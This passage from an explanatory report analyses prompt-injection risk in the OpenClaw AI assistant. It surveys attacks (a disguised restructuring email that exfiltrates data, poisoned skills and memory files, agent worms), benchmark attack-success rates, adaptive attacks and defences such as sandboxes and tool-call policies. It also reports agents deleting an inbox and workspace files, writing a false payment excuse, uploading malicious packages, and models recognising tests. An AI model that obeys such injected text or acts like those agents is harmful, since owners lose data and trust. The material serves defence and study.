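Some of the fault still lies with the model, despite the comparison with `echo`. Developers connect a mailbox to a language model, and not to `echo`, because they expect the model to distinguish the parent's request from the stranger's. The more often it succeeds, the safer the same program becomes. But excors does show how much the program leaves to the model. This explanation also covers more of Krebs's incidents than a missing line between data and code does. No stranger's text misled Summer Yue's assistant, but OpenClaw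 still acted on unreliable output without checking it.

### What isolation costs

In a comment under Krebs's article, a reader called mark asked how an assistant with access to everything differs from a computer that an attacker has taken over, apart from the owner having downloaded it. The assistant is supposed to act for its owner, but a successful prompt injection makes it act for the attacker instead, which is why Wilson, in the article, wanted it isolated.

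The best-known objection to Wilson's advice came from a Slashdot commenter, who agreed that heavily isolated sandboxes were the only known fix but added that this "kind of defeats their purposes". On KrebsOnSecurity, a commenter called Impossibly Stupid objected more harshly, in reply to Wilson's remark about people who simply install OpenClaw on their laptops. Impossibly Stupid wrote that running it unprotected is the only way to get the productivity gain, and that even a little security would turn it back into ordinary computing. Another Slashdot commenter was willing to accept isolation, and planned to run an agent in a container on a small Mac, with an older machine supplying a larger model.

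Isolating an assistant in a container limits it little if it researches holiday destinations or works on a copy of a software project, but much more if it handles mail, because isolation protects the mailbox only if the assistant can't log in to it. The objection is therefore strongest for the use that Krebs calls OpenClaw's most rewarding, which is complete access to a person's digital life.

Jamieson O'Reilly, whose research features in Krebs's article, had become OpenClaw's security adviser in February. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he said it was fine to experiment with the program on a separate machine, with its own email address and messaging account, as long as the owner gives it information only when it needs it. The parent could then forward the school's emails to the assistant and keep the invoices elsewhere. This is less convenient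 than handing over the whole inbox, but the assistant would still be somewhat useful.

One Slashdot commenter, who compared AIs to lying teenagers, would let them do nothing but send their owner's messages. This rule would have saved Yue's inbox, but it protects poorly against theft if the assistant can also read private mail, because messages are an easy way to send data out.

### Rules that do not depend on the model

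Commenting on the article, Richard Steven Hack argued that AI is inherently probabilistic and that nobody can secure it from within. Hack said more instructions in the prompt won't solve the problem, so developers have to impose deterministic systems from outside. glum_hippo replied that this is true of language models but not of all AI, and agreed that useful agents will need many more deterministic rules and tools. On LWN, flewellyn had asked on 9 March why developers were connecting a model's output directly to programs that act on it, with no filter in between.

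Hack's conclusion is better than the reason given for it. A developer can remove the deliberate randomness from a language model's replies by making it choose the most probable token at every step, but the model might then follow instructions in a stranger's email every time. Predictable output on tested texts doesn't guarantee how the model will handle untested ones.

Citing Yue's inbox, Josh Devon wrote, "You can't secure a non-deterministic system with a polite request". Devon argued that an agent will treat an instruction to confirm first as optional if it finds deletion the most efficient route to its goal. Devon's firm, Sondera, had released a free OpenClaw extension that intercepts each tool call and blocks any that the owner's written policy forbids, regardless of the model's output.

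By Yue's account, the instruction was no longer in the context, so the model could not have treated it as a suggestion. The remedy works in either case, but someone has to think of the rule in advance.

### Better models

Colin, who uses coding agents and has seen them behave well, suspected that cheap models were part of the trouble. In a comment on KrebsOnSecurity, Colin wrote that people probably run OpenClaw on such models, which make significantly more mistakes than something like Claude Opus, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Another commenter, Mike, agreed that quality matters a great deal but replied that not everyone can afford the best models all the time. These users have to accept lower reliability to have an assistant at all.

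OpenClaw's design lends some support to Mike's reply. The default timer alone sends the model 48 prompts a day, so an owner who pays for each one has a reason to choose a cheaper model.

Colin offered no figures on which models people were using, so it was right to qualify the claim with "probably". The claim is also about mistakes, whereas much of the article is about attacks. A model can do its owner's work very well and still follow a well-written request from somebody else. How much better the more expensive models are at refusing such requests would have to be measured. Even the most expensive model would not have put a password on an exposed control panel or removed a malicious skill from ClawHub.

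### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

Krebs had called prompt injection "machines social engineering other machines". Social engineering means deceiving people into giving away access or information, for example by pretending to be from the IT department. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published three days after Krebs's article, did not mention it but based an approach to security on the same idea.

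Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu of OpenAI explain that early attacks could be as simple as adding an instruction for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. Newer models are harder to fool that way, so attackers have made their instructions sound like ordinary business. The post reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It mixes routine tasks with an instruction to send an employee's details to an outside address, and includes a claim that the assistant is already fully authorised to handle such things.

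In testing, the email worked 50% of the time. That figure covers one email and one user request, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials. The request also made the attack easier, because the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might cover the process for new employees. Following up on details in the emails was therefore part of the task.

Many companies recommend an "AI firewall", which examines incoming text and tries to separate attacks from normal content. OpenAI concludes from attacks like this one that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary background.

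OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer support employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to this employee, and others may threaten them. The employer gives the employee rules but expects some of the lies to work, so it also uses software that limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious emails. This keeps the loss small when a lie succeeds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the assistant's position and building those.

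This comparison covers a kind of harm that even a perfect separation of data and code would not prevent. For example, an email that gives a false address for the accountant contains no instruction to ignore.

The likeness has limits, though. A support worker may believe a customer's story but will rarely mistake the customer's letter for an order from the manager, whereas Ye and colleagues found that a language model can make that mistake. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, so an attacker can practise on one copy and use whatever works on the others.

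OpenAI also had an interest in presenting prompt injection as a familiar risk that a company can manage, because it sells assistants. Its post is more optimistic than the NCSC's. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model is trained to refuse them, and that another check, Safe Url, looks for data being sent out. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but concedes that using one won't always be practical or affordable. Two days earlier on LWN, rgmoore had made the same comparison but was more pessimistic, arguing that teaching users about security has never been very good at preventing their errors.

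### The prediction of a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. On 5 March, three days before Krebs's article, *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) treated the attack on Cline as the first real hint of an AI agent worm. Christine Lemmer-Webber works at Spritely, which advocates capability-based security, the approach used to repair Hardy's compiler. Lemmer-Webber expected the next attacker to also give the installed assistant instructions.

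The prediction was unusually specific. Lemmer-Webber wrote that the first major worm would have these features:

- It would start in a project that uses AI tools to review or write code.
- That project would be open-source.
- The worm would use the login details it found on each machine to spread to other projects.
- It would behave unpredictably and probably change its technique from one attack to the next, which would make it hard to detect.

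Lemmer-Webber advised open-source developers to stop relying on such tools and warned that a worm would also reach people who had never used them. Lemmer-Webber argued that sandboxes would offer only limited protection, because agents are "fundamentally confused deputy machines" that mix whatever authority their owners give them. On 7 March, JoeBuck predicted on LWN that worms based on OpenClaw would appear soon.

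Nine months later, the prediction has partly come true. Worms that spread through open-source packages by stealing login details are now common. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described several campaigns in October that all used the same loop. A poisoned package steals a developer's publishing credentials, adds itself to every package those credentials can reach, and repeats the process. This matches what Lemmer-Webber expected about open source and stolen logins, but the loop is an automated script that doesn't need a language model to make decisions.

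At least one worm has spread through AI coding assistants. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, reported in July on SANDWORM_MODE, which steals developers' keys and spreads through their coding assistants using a fake server that offers the assistants tools. It is a poor test of the prediction because researchers had apparently first seen the worm in February, before Lemmer-Webber wrote.

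The unpredictable kind of worm exists in the laboratory. In June, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reported on a prototype that learns as it spreads. Its makers hope it will help people prepare for such attacks. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) explained that the worm uses AI to make decisions that human hackers would normally make, and reported that some experts saw no reason to panic. Researchers have also got a worm to spread between OpenClaw assistants on a test network.

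On 11 May, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public collection of software for the Ruby programming language. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, believe that these were OpenAI's own internal agents. The agents tried to steal users' keys by exploiting a previously unreported flaw, and the researchers don't know whether the theft succeeded. The attack wasn't a worm, because the packages didn't spread on their own after the agents uploaded them.

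None of these cases has all four features that Lemmer-Webber listed. It is still reasonable to fear a worm that spreads among real open-source projects and uses a language model to choose its methods. But ordinary worms have spread widely without a language model, which suggests that attackers may not have needed one.

### Governments

China's authorities reacted first and most strongly, because OpenClaw was very popular there and the big cloud companies offered to install it with one click. On 10 March, the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default settings were "extremely fragile". *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT also described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and OpenClaw may hand over the user's system keys after reading it.

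CNCERT advised strengthening network controls, strictly managing plugin sources and installing updates. Strict network controls might stop the keys from leaving the machine. But an up-to-date OpenClaw with no plugins from strangers can still read the attacker's web page, so the advice addresses the warning's other dangers better than this one.

heise online's *AI bot hype in China* reported, citing Bloomberg, that government agencies, state companies and banks had told staff not to install OpenClaw on work devices. Some employees had to report it to their managers and might have to remove it. In some cases the prohibition was total and may have extended to the families of military personnel. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* called this a ban in its headline and a warning in its text. There was no general ban for the public, and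 local governments went on announcing subsidies for companies that built products on OpenClaw.

More detailed guidelines followed on 22 March. Under them, according to Cui (2026) in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, individual users should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine or container, never with administrator rights, and should keep sensitive personal data away from it. Keeping that data away would remove one part of the lethal trifecta, but it would also remove the inbox, the calendar and most of what people install OpenClaw for, so the Slashdot commenter's objection also applies to the official advice.

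Cui also describes an alert saying that OpenClaw's remote access requires no authentication. That conflicts with OpenClaw's documentation of 10 March, which says password or token authentication is on by default. The alert may have referred to older versions or misconfigured copies.

Hong Kong's emergency response centre, HKCERT (2026), advised organisations on 12 March to manage OpenClaw as a high-privilege automation platform, not a chat tool. It warned about fake installers carrying malware and a flaw, fixed on 26 February, that had let malicious websites take over a developer's assistant. HKCERT did not mention prompt injection, but it told users to be suspicious if an agent asked them to paste commands or enter a system password.

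ThaiCERT put prompt injection in the title of its 16 March notice, *Warning for OpenClaw Users*. It explained that private data can leak as soon as the assistant produces a reply containing a link, even if the user never clicks it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) at the end of May.

### Security chiefs and Nvidia

After the Chinese warnings, Infosecurity Magazine asked several specialists what companies' security chiefs should do. Fernando Tucci of Trend Micro came closest to Krebs's claim about data and code, saying that OpenClaw reads untrusted emails and web pages with high privileges and "lacks enforceable boundaries between perception and execution". O'Reilly and Walt Powell of the IT company CDW also considered prompt injection the main worry. Diana Kelley of Noma Security thought malicious skills were more urgent,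 since researchers had found more than 820 among the roughly 10,700 on the public marketplace.

None of these practitioners recommended that every company ban OpenClaw. Kelley accepted that a ban may suit heavily regulated businesses, but other companies already had staff using it without permission. Tucci called a blanket ban "lazy" because it would only lead people to hide their use of the program. Tucci, Powell and Kelley all work for companies that sell security or IT services, and O'Reilly was advising OpenClaw, so none of them stood to gain if companies stopped using AI assistants. Even so, O'Reilly said there was no risk-free way to use the program and would not give it unrestricted access to O'Reilly's own business.

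The magazine's precautions include isolation, human approval before the assistant runs commands, and separate agents for jobs with different levels of risk. Two others directly concern data and code. Companies should treat every skill as executable code and read it before installing it. They should also keep passwords out of the model's context and let the tools fetch them when needed, because an email can't trick a model into revealing a password it has never received.

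Nvidia responded with a product, NemoClaw, which it introduced at its annual conference on 16 March, eight days after Krebs's article, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026). NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with OpenShell, which runs the assistant in a sandbox. Nvidia's developers explain that OpenShell denies permissions by default and enforces its rules in a process separate from the assistant. Without that separation, a misled assistant could rewrite the rules, as OpenClaw's model had been able to do with some of the program's own settings.

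This is much the same remedy that excors, Hack and Devon had called for, and excors was wrong to think that nobody wanted to limit what the surrounding program can do. Nvidia had a commercial reason to want such limits, because companies will buy more of its computers if they believe that the assistants running on them are safe. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community* quotes Jensen Huang calling OpenClaw "the operating system for personal AI" and lists the Nvidia computers that could run such assistants day and night.

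glum_hippo, who wanted more deterministic rules, mentioned NemoClaw by name under Krebs's article as something not to trust yet, but possibly useful one day. At the end of May, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* still described both NemoClaw and OpenShell as early previews.

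## How well models resist injected instructions

Colin, the commenter who suspected that cheap models were part of OpenClaw's trouble, gave no figures. Researchers, developers and security companies have since published many. The best models of late 2026 follow injected instructions far less often than the models people were using when Krebs wrote, but the measured rate depends heavily on the test. The same model can follow them 0% of the time in one test and 10% in another.

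### Training, marking and screening

Developers can't yet enforce a line between data and code inside a model, so they try to make the model less likely to act on instructions in a stranger's text. One way is to train it to rank instructions by source, in what is usually called an instruction hierarchy. The operator's rules come first, then the user's requests, and text that a tool returns has no authority of its own.

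During training, the model processes many conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to fetch the user's invoices. Training makes the model more likely to write the summary and less likely to fetch the invoices. OpenAI has partly automated the search for attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for attacks that worked.

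The ranking is only a learned tendency and has the same weakness as role tags, so a model may still rank a stranger's email too high.

A model that resists injected instructions can still fail at the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that injected instructions took over 19.6% of attacked runs on average. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the figure was only 8.4%, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack.

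Developers can also mark untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to do this: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, or encoding all of it in another form. OpenClaw's warning label is a simple form of delimiting. All three methods depend on the model having learned what the marks mean.

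Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in each email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, which made the model less likely to respond to them. Summaries of the emails stayed mostly as good as before. This effect is useful but has little to do with telling the model who wrote the text. It depends on how the attack's words divide into tokens, and the researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

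In screening, a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, scores incoming text on how much it resembles an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program blocks the text or warns the main model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test results, reports that in tests with a web browser, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.4% of the time without Anthropic's added safeguards, which include classifiers, and 7.4% of the time with them. For the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 55.4% to 4.1%.

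The gain was apparently much smaller in tests where the model operates a whole computer. Without safeguards, single attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12.0% of the time. manveerc reports in *The Prompt Injection Problem* that first attempts still succeeded 8% of the time with every safeguard on.

A classifier can't treat everything suspicious as an attack, because most mail is harmless. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, and that one email in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 emails, it would catch 95 attacks, miss five and flag 999 harmless messages. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the five but flag more harmless mail. An attacker can also keep rewording an email until its score falls below whatever threshold the developer chooses.

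### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Developers have usually tested new defences on a fixed set of known attacks, which can give misleading results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaking or prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence and kept refining them. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

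Marking was among the techniques that failed. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 12 defences also included some that relied on training the model against known attacks. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario.

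These attackers had large amounts of computing power and, in some experiments, access to the inside of the model. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort that would take, so a criminal with only a laptop should not expect a 90% success rate. They also tested the defences one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. Their results are still a good reason to distrust any figure that comes only from old attacks, because a defence can stop those and still fail against new ones.

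### The public email challenge

The most encouraging evidence about OpenClaw comes from a public contest. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (25 June 2026), Fernando Irarrázaval describes inviting anybody to email an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu and try to get it to reveal a file of secrets. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secrets never leaked. Some senders pretended to be an OpenClaw administrator or to be handling an emergency, and several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian.

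Fiu's protection was a few lines in its instructions telling it never to reveal passwords, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. The model referred back to these lines in its written reasoning.

If every email had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But there are several reasons to expect a higher success rate elsewhere.

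To save money, Irarrázaval told Fiu not to reply to emails. Fiu could still reply, and the post quotes one answer, but most attackers learned nothing from their attempts. They sent about three emails each on average. Irarrázaval considers 20 emails in a conversation more dangerous than 20 separate ones, because a conversation lets an attacker explore what the assistant will and won't do.

Fiu also had unusually good reason to be suspicious. At first it processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it warier of the emails that followed. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. But by about the 500th email, Fiu had written in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. If OpenClaw added that note to later contexts, as it does with its long-term memory file, a fresh context would not have removed the suspicion. Most people's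 inboxes contain few attacks, and their assistants get no warning before one arrives.

The contest had a single target, and the instructions named the file the attackers wanted. The contest did not show whether a stranger could give Fiu a false address for an accountant or get it to delete mail. It also did not measure how useful Fiu remained, since an assistant that ignored every email would have had the same perfect record.

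Opus 4.6 did much worse in Anthropic's own tests of computer use. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) cites the figures from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests of the model. About 18% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and nearly 80% succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, over 50% still succeeded within 200 attempts. In coding tests, no attack succeeded. The computer-use results are compatible with the email contest, because Anthropic's automated attacker was far more persistent than Fiu's correspondents and the model was doing a different job. They show that Fiu's record depended on its situation as much as on the model.

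Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, but still would not trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. That view seems about right for an assistant with a strong model, a narrow job and explicit rules.

### Academic tests of OpenClaw

Several academic tests give much worse figures for OpenClaw, but two of the most widely repeated are easy to misread. One, cited in a survey by Jin and colleagues, is that OpenClaw is 57% robust to prompt injection. It comes from *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the program in February with one model, MiniMax M2.1. The audit used 34 test cases in six categories of risk, and 57% of the cases in one category ended safely.

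Hu and colleagues don't give the number of cases in that category. Based on their total and the percentages for the other categories, there were almost certainly seven, four of which had safe outcomes. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of safe outcomes anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

The category also combines prompt injection with jailbreaking. In Hu and colleagues' example, the user asks the assistant to write a supplier a false explanation for a late payment, and it does. That is a bad result, but it isn't prompt injection, because the instruction came from the user. The assistant did worst when the user's instructions were ambiguous, failing every case in that category, and no attacker was involved there either. In a case from another category, the user told it only to protect the environment, and it deleted some of the files in its workspace.

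The other number, 17%, comes from *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* by Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), who ran 47 scenarios with six models and no added protection. OpenClaw withstood between 17% and 83% of the scenarios, depending on the model. They also give 17% as the average for one category, attempts to reach files outside a designated folder. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports this category average as the average across all 47 scenarios. Many of the scenarios were again direct requests to the assistant. In the tests without added protection, only the model's judgement kept the assistant inside the folder.

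Two other studies measured something closer to prompt injection. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found compromise rates of 37% with GPT-5.2, 35% with Llama 4 Maverick and 31% with DeepSeek-R1. Without any injection, the rates were still 7% to 10%, because the assistants sometimes made mistakes on their own. Injection therefore added somewhat less than the full 31% to 37%.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested a live copy of OpenClaw with four models. Instructions the researchers inserted into a skill's documentation worked 75% of the time with Claude Sonnet, 40% with Gemini, 35% with GPT-5.4 and 3.3% with Claude Opus. A user who read only this result might conclude that choosing Opus nearly solves the problem.

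In the same experiments, when the researchers put false information in MEMORY.md, the attack succeeded in a later session 90.8% of the time on average across the four models. Harmful scripts inside a skill succeeded at least 77% of the time with every model. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports that poisoning any one kind of saved material raised the overall success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. A model can be very good at ignoring a stranger's instruction and still act on false information in its own notes, which is how the false address for the accountant would cause harm.

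*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found the same weaknesses using 205 test cases. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini resisted attacks relatively poorly when it took in outside material and when it updated its saved state. Attacks succeeded in more categories when OpenClaw used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Models released later in 2026

All these tests of OpenClaw used models from the first months of 2026 or earlier. Newer models do much better, at least where the same organisation has tested both generations in roughly the same way. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for coding, and The Decoder reports the results of a test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's October figures come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), which takes the score for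 indirect injection from a blog's analysis of the system card. The last row comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test that plants attacks in realistic office tasks.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, older model | Attacks that succeeded, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: operating a computer, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| Anthropic: coding, with an adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
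| Gray Swan: after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI: indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |
| PromptArmor: office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, and even those need care. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding but a 2.09% success rate against the later Opus 4.8, probably because Anthropic had made the test harder. If OpenAI's two tests were alike, its smaller model seems to have got slightly worse, from 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna in August to 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna in October.

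On PromptArmor's test, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 2.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 10.0%. The margins of error are about 2 and 4 percentage points, so Gemini's lead over Fable is probably real, but Fable and GPT-6 Astra are too close to rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. But Opus 5.5 refused users' own malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so resisting injection and refusing a user are evidently separate skills.

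The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests and 33.3% of the time in PromptArmor's. None of the attacks in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios worked on Opus 5, but 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% succeeded in PromptArmor's. PromptArmor sells security services and promotes its benchmark as the one with the highest success rates against leading models, so it has a reason to pick attacks that work, though a real attacker would do the same. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor had earlier got Anthropic's Cowork assistant to send out private data when it was running on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

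*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), an academic test from November, planted instructions in synthetic technical documents. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the much older GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% for three small models that anyone can download. Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt to override its instructions and 98% of attempts to extract data. Its 10.7% average must therefore hide considerably worse results against other kinds of attack.

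These figures largely support Colin's suspicion about cheap models. They also support Mike's reply that not everyone can afford the best, since the models with the worst results include many that people choose for their price. But newer models are not always more resistant. On PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 50.0% of the time against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Resistance seems to depend on whether the developer has trained the model for it.

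Laboratory results may also overstate how well a model resists injected instructions if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of conversations that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The audits covered behaviour in general, not prompt injection specifically. Still, Fiu's note about a security exercise shows that a model can also conclude it is being tested when strangers are attacking it.

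### A thousand attempts

Even a very low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The attacker gets nothing only if all *n* attempts fail, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, 24 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.43% that Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview, the attacker would need 161. The number *n* counts only attacks, and most people's assistants will read far more mail than attacks.

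Real attempts are not independent, however, because some tasks and settings are much easier to attack than others. A target that has withstood 100 attempts is probably one of the difficult ones. At the 18% per-attempt rate for Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have been enough for a success rate of 79%, but Anthropic's attacker needed about 200. The attacker must have succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others.

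In an extreme case, one assistant in 1,000 always obeys a certain email and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, but sending the email 1,000 times to the same assistant is no more likely to work than sending it once, so the formula greatly overstates the danger to the owner of one assistant. An attacker who sends the email once to each of 1,000 randomly chosen assistants still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that obeys.

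Suspicion can also help the defender, as it did when obvious attacks made Fiu warier of the rest of the batch. But if an attacker learns from each failure, the chance of success rises and the formula understates the danger. An attacker can test 1,000 versions of an email on a private copy of OpenClaw and send the victim only the one that worked best, whose chance of success may be far higher than 0.1%. The email that OpenAI described in March worked half the time. The attacker can't reproduce the victim's memory, instructions and other mail, so these tests are imperfect.

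Many owners also use the same model with similar settings, so their assistants are likely to fail together. If 1,000 assistants each have a 0.1% chance of obeying a malicious email, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, there will usually be no victims or only a few. If the assistants are nearly identical, the email will usually work on none of them but occasionally on almost all.

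One successful injection can also lead to further attempts. Cross describes a report that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, had found injected instructions that copied themselves into an agent's email replies, files and Slack messages. In a real company, the next assistant would receive the instruction from a colleague's account, and its owner might well have told it to do what that colleague asks.

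The formula is therefore most likely to overestimate the risk from a stranger who repeats the same few tricks on one assistant and never sees a reply, and to underestimate the risk from someone who has practised beforehand. Most of the people who wrote to Fiu were probably strangers of the first kind, since they sent about three emails each and had no replies to learn from. Their failure is weak evidence about an attacker who has spent a month practising on a private copy of the same assistant.

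## Limits that can be enforced outside the model

A limit enforced by the software around a model doesn't depend on the model refusing a malicious instruction, so it holds even against an email that an attacker has spent a month refining. These limits differ widely in what they protect and in how much they reduce the assistant's usefulness.

### Isolation

James Wilson recommends isolating the assistant in a virtual machine on a separate network with a firewall. If the parent does this and a stranger's email gets the assistant to run a harmful command, the command runs inside the virtual machine, so it can damage the files there but not the parent's documents or the other computers in the house. This is true of any command unless the isolation software has a flaw.

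Isolation doesn't protect the parent's mailbox while the assistant can log in to it. The firewall doesn't help either, because it must allow connections to the mail service for the assistant to read mail, and the stolen invoices can leave over the same connection.

Isolation can at least keep some logins from the assistant. Docker (2026), a company that makes container software, describes running OpenClaw in a small virtual machine with a proxy between it and the internet. The proxy can refuse connections to unknown sites. It also adds the owner's key for the language model service to outgoing requests, so the assistant never holds the key and can't leak it to an attacker. A misled assistant could still use the service through the proxy.

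OpenClaw's own sandbox is narrower. According to OpenClaw, as of the June release only the tools run inside it, while the gateway stays on the real machine and the owner can exempt particular tools. One setting sandboxes group chats and other side conversations but not the owner's main one. With that setting, if the parent asks about the school's emails in the main conversation, any command a stranger's email triggers will run outside the sandbox. The sandbox also gives tools a separate workspace by default, so the owner has to grant access to any files the assistant needs. As some commenters on Krebs's article objected, much of this defeats the purpose of having an assistant.

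### Reduced privilege

David C cites a rule under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This rule would protect the parent's mail from deletion as well as theft. If ordinary software enforces it, the stranger gains nothing by misleading the model, because the model can't do anything the stranger couldn't already do. But when the context contains text from several people, the model can keep only the privileges they all share, which for an ordinary inbox means almost none.

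A more practical version divides the work between two agents. OpenClaw suggests a reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, which summarises untrusted content for the main agent. The reader can't forward the invoices, but its summary of a stranger's email is still partly the stranger's text. If the reader repeats a planted instruction, the main agent will read it with all its tools available. Under David C's rule, the main agent would have to give up its privileges when the summary arrived, which would leave little point in having two agents.

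The arrangement probably still reduces the risk, since the summary may leave the instruction out, but it takes some care to set up. OpenClaw can give each incoming Gmail message its own conversation, but the agent still has its tools there. Any agent can also message any other by default, so the owner has to restrict what the reading agent can send to the main agent.

### Written rules for tool calls

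A program can check every tool call against a written rule before carrying it out, as Josh Devon's extension for OpenClaw does. If the rule allows invoices to go only to the accountant's address, the program will refuse to send them anywhere else, whether the model was misled or made a mistake.

It is hard to write rules that cover every harmful call. Some rules list what is forbidden. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports that Shan and colleagues proposed a defence that includes more than 55 patterns of risky operations. An attacker can get past such a list by finding a harmful action that isn't on it. A list of permitted actions is safer because the program refuses anything its author didn't foresee.

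Permitted actions can do harm when combined. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tidies files using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Both seem harmless, but a misled assistant could use them to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

An owner who permits a command such as Python permits almost everything, because Python runs any program it receives. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two partial remedies. The owner can permit Python only with a particular script, or require approval whenever the command itself contains program code.

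Somebody also has to write the rules and update them. The parent would need to list every address that may receive invoices and change the list when the accountant moves. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", and that he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field.

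### Human confirmation

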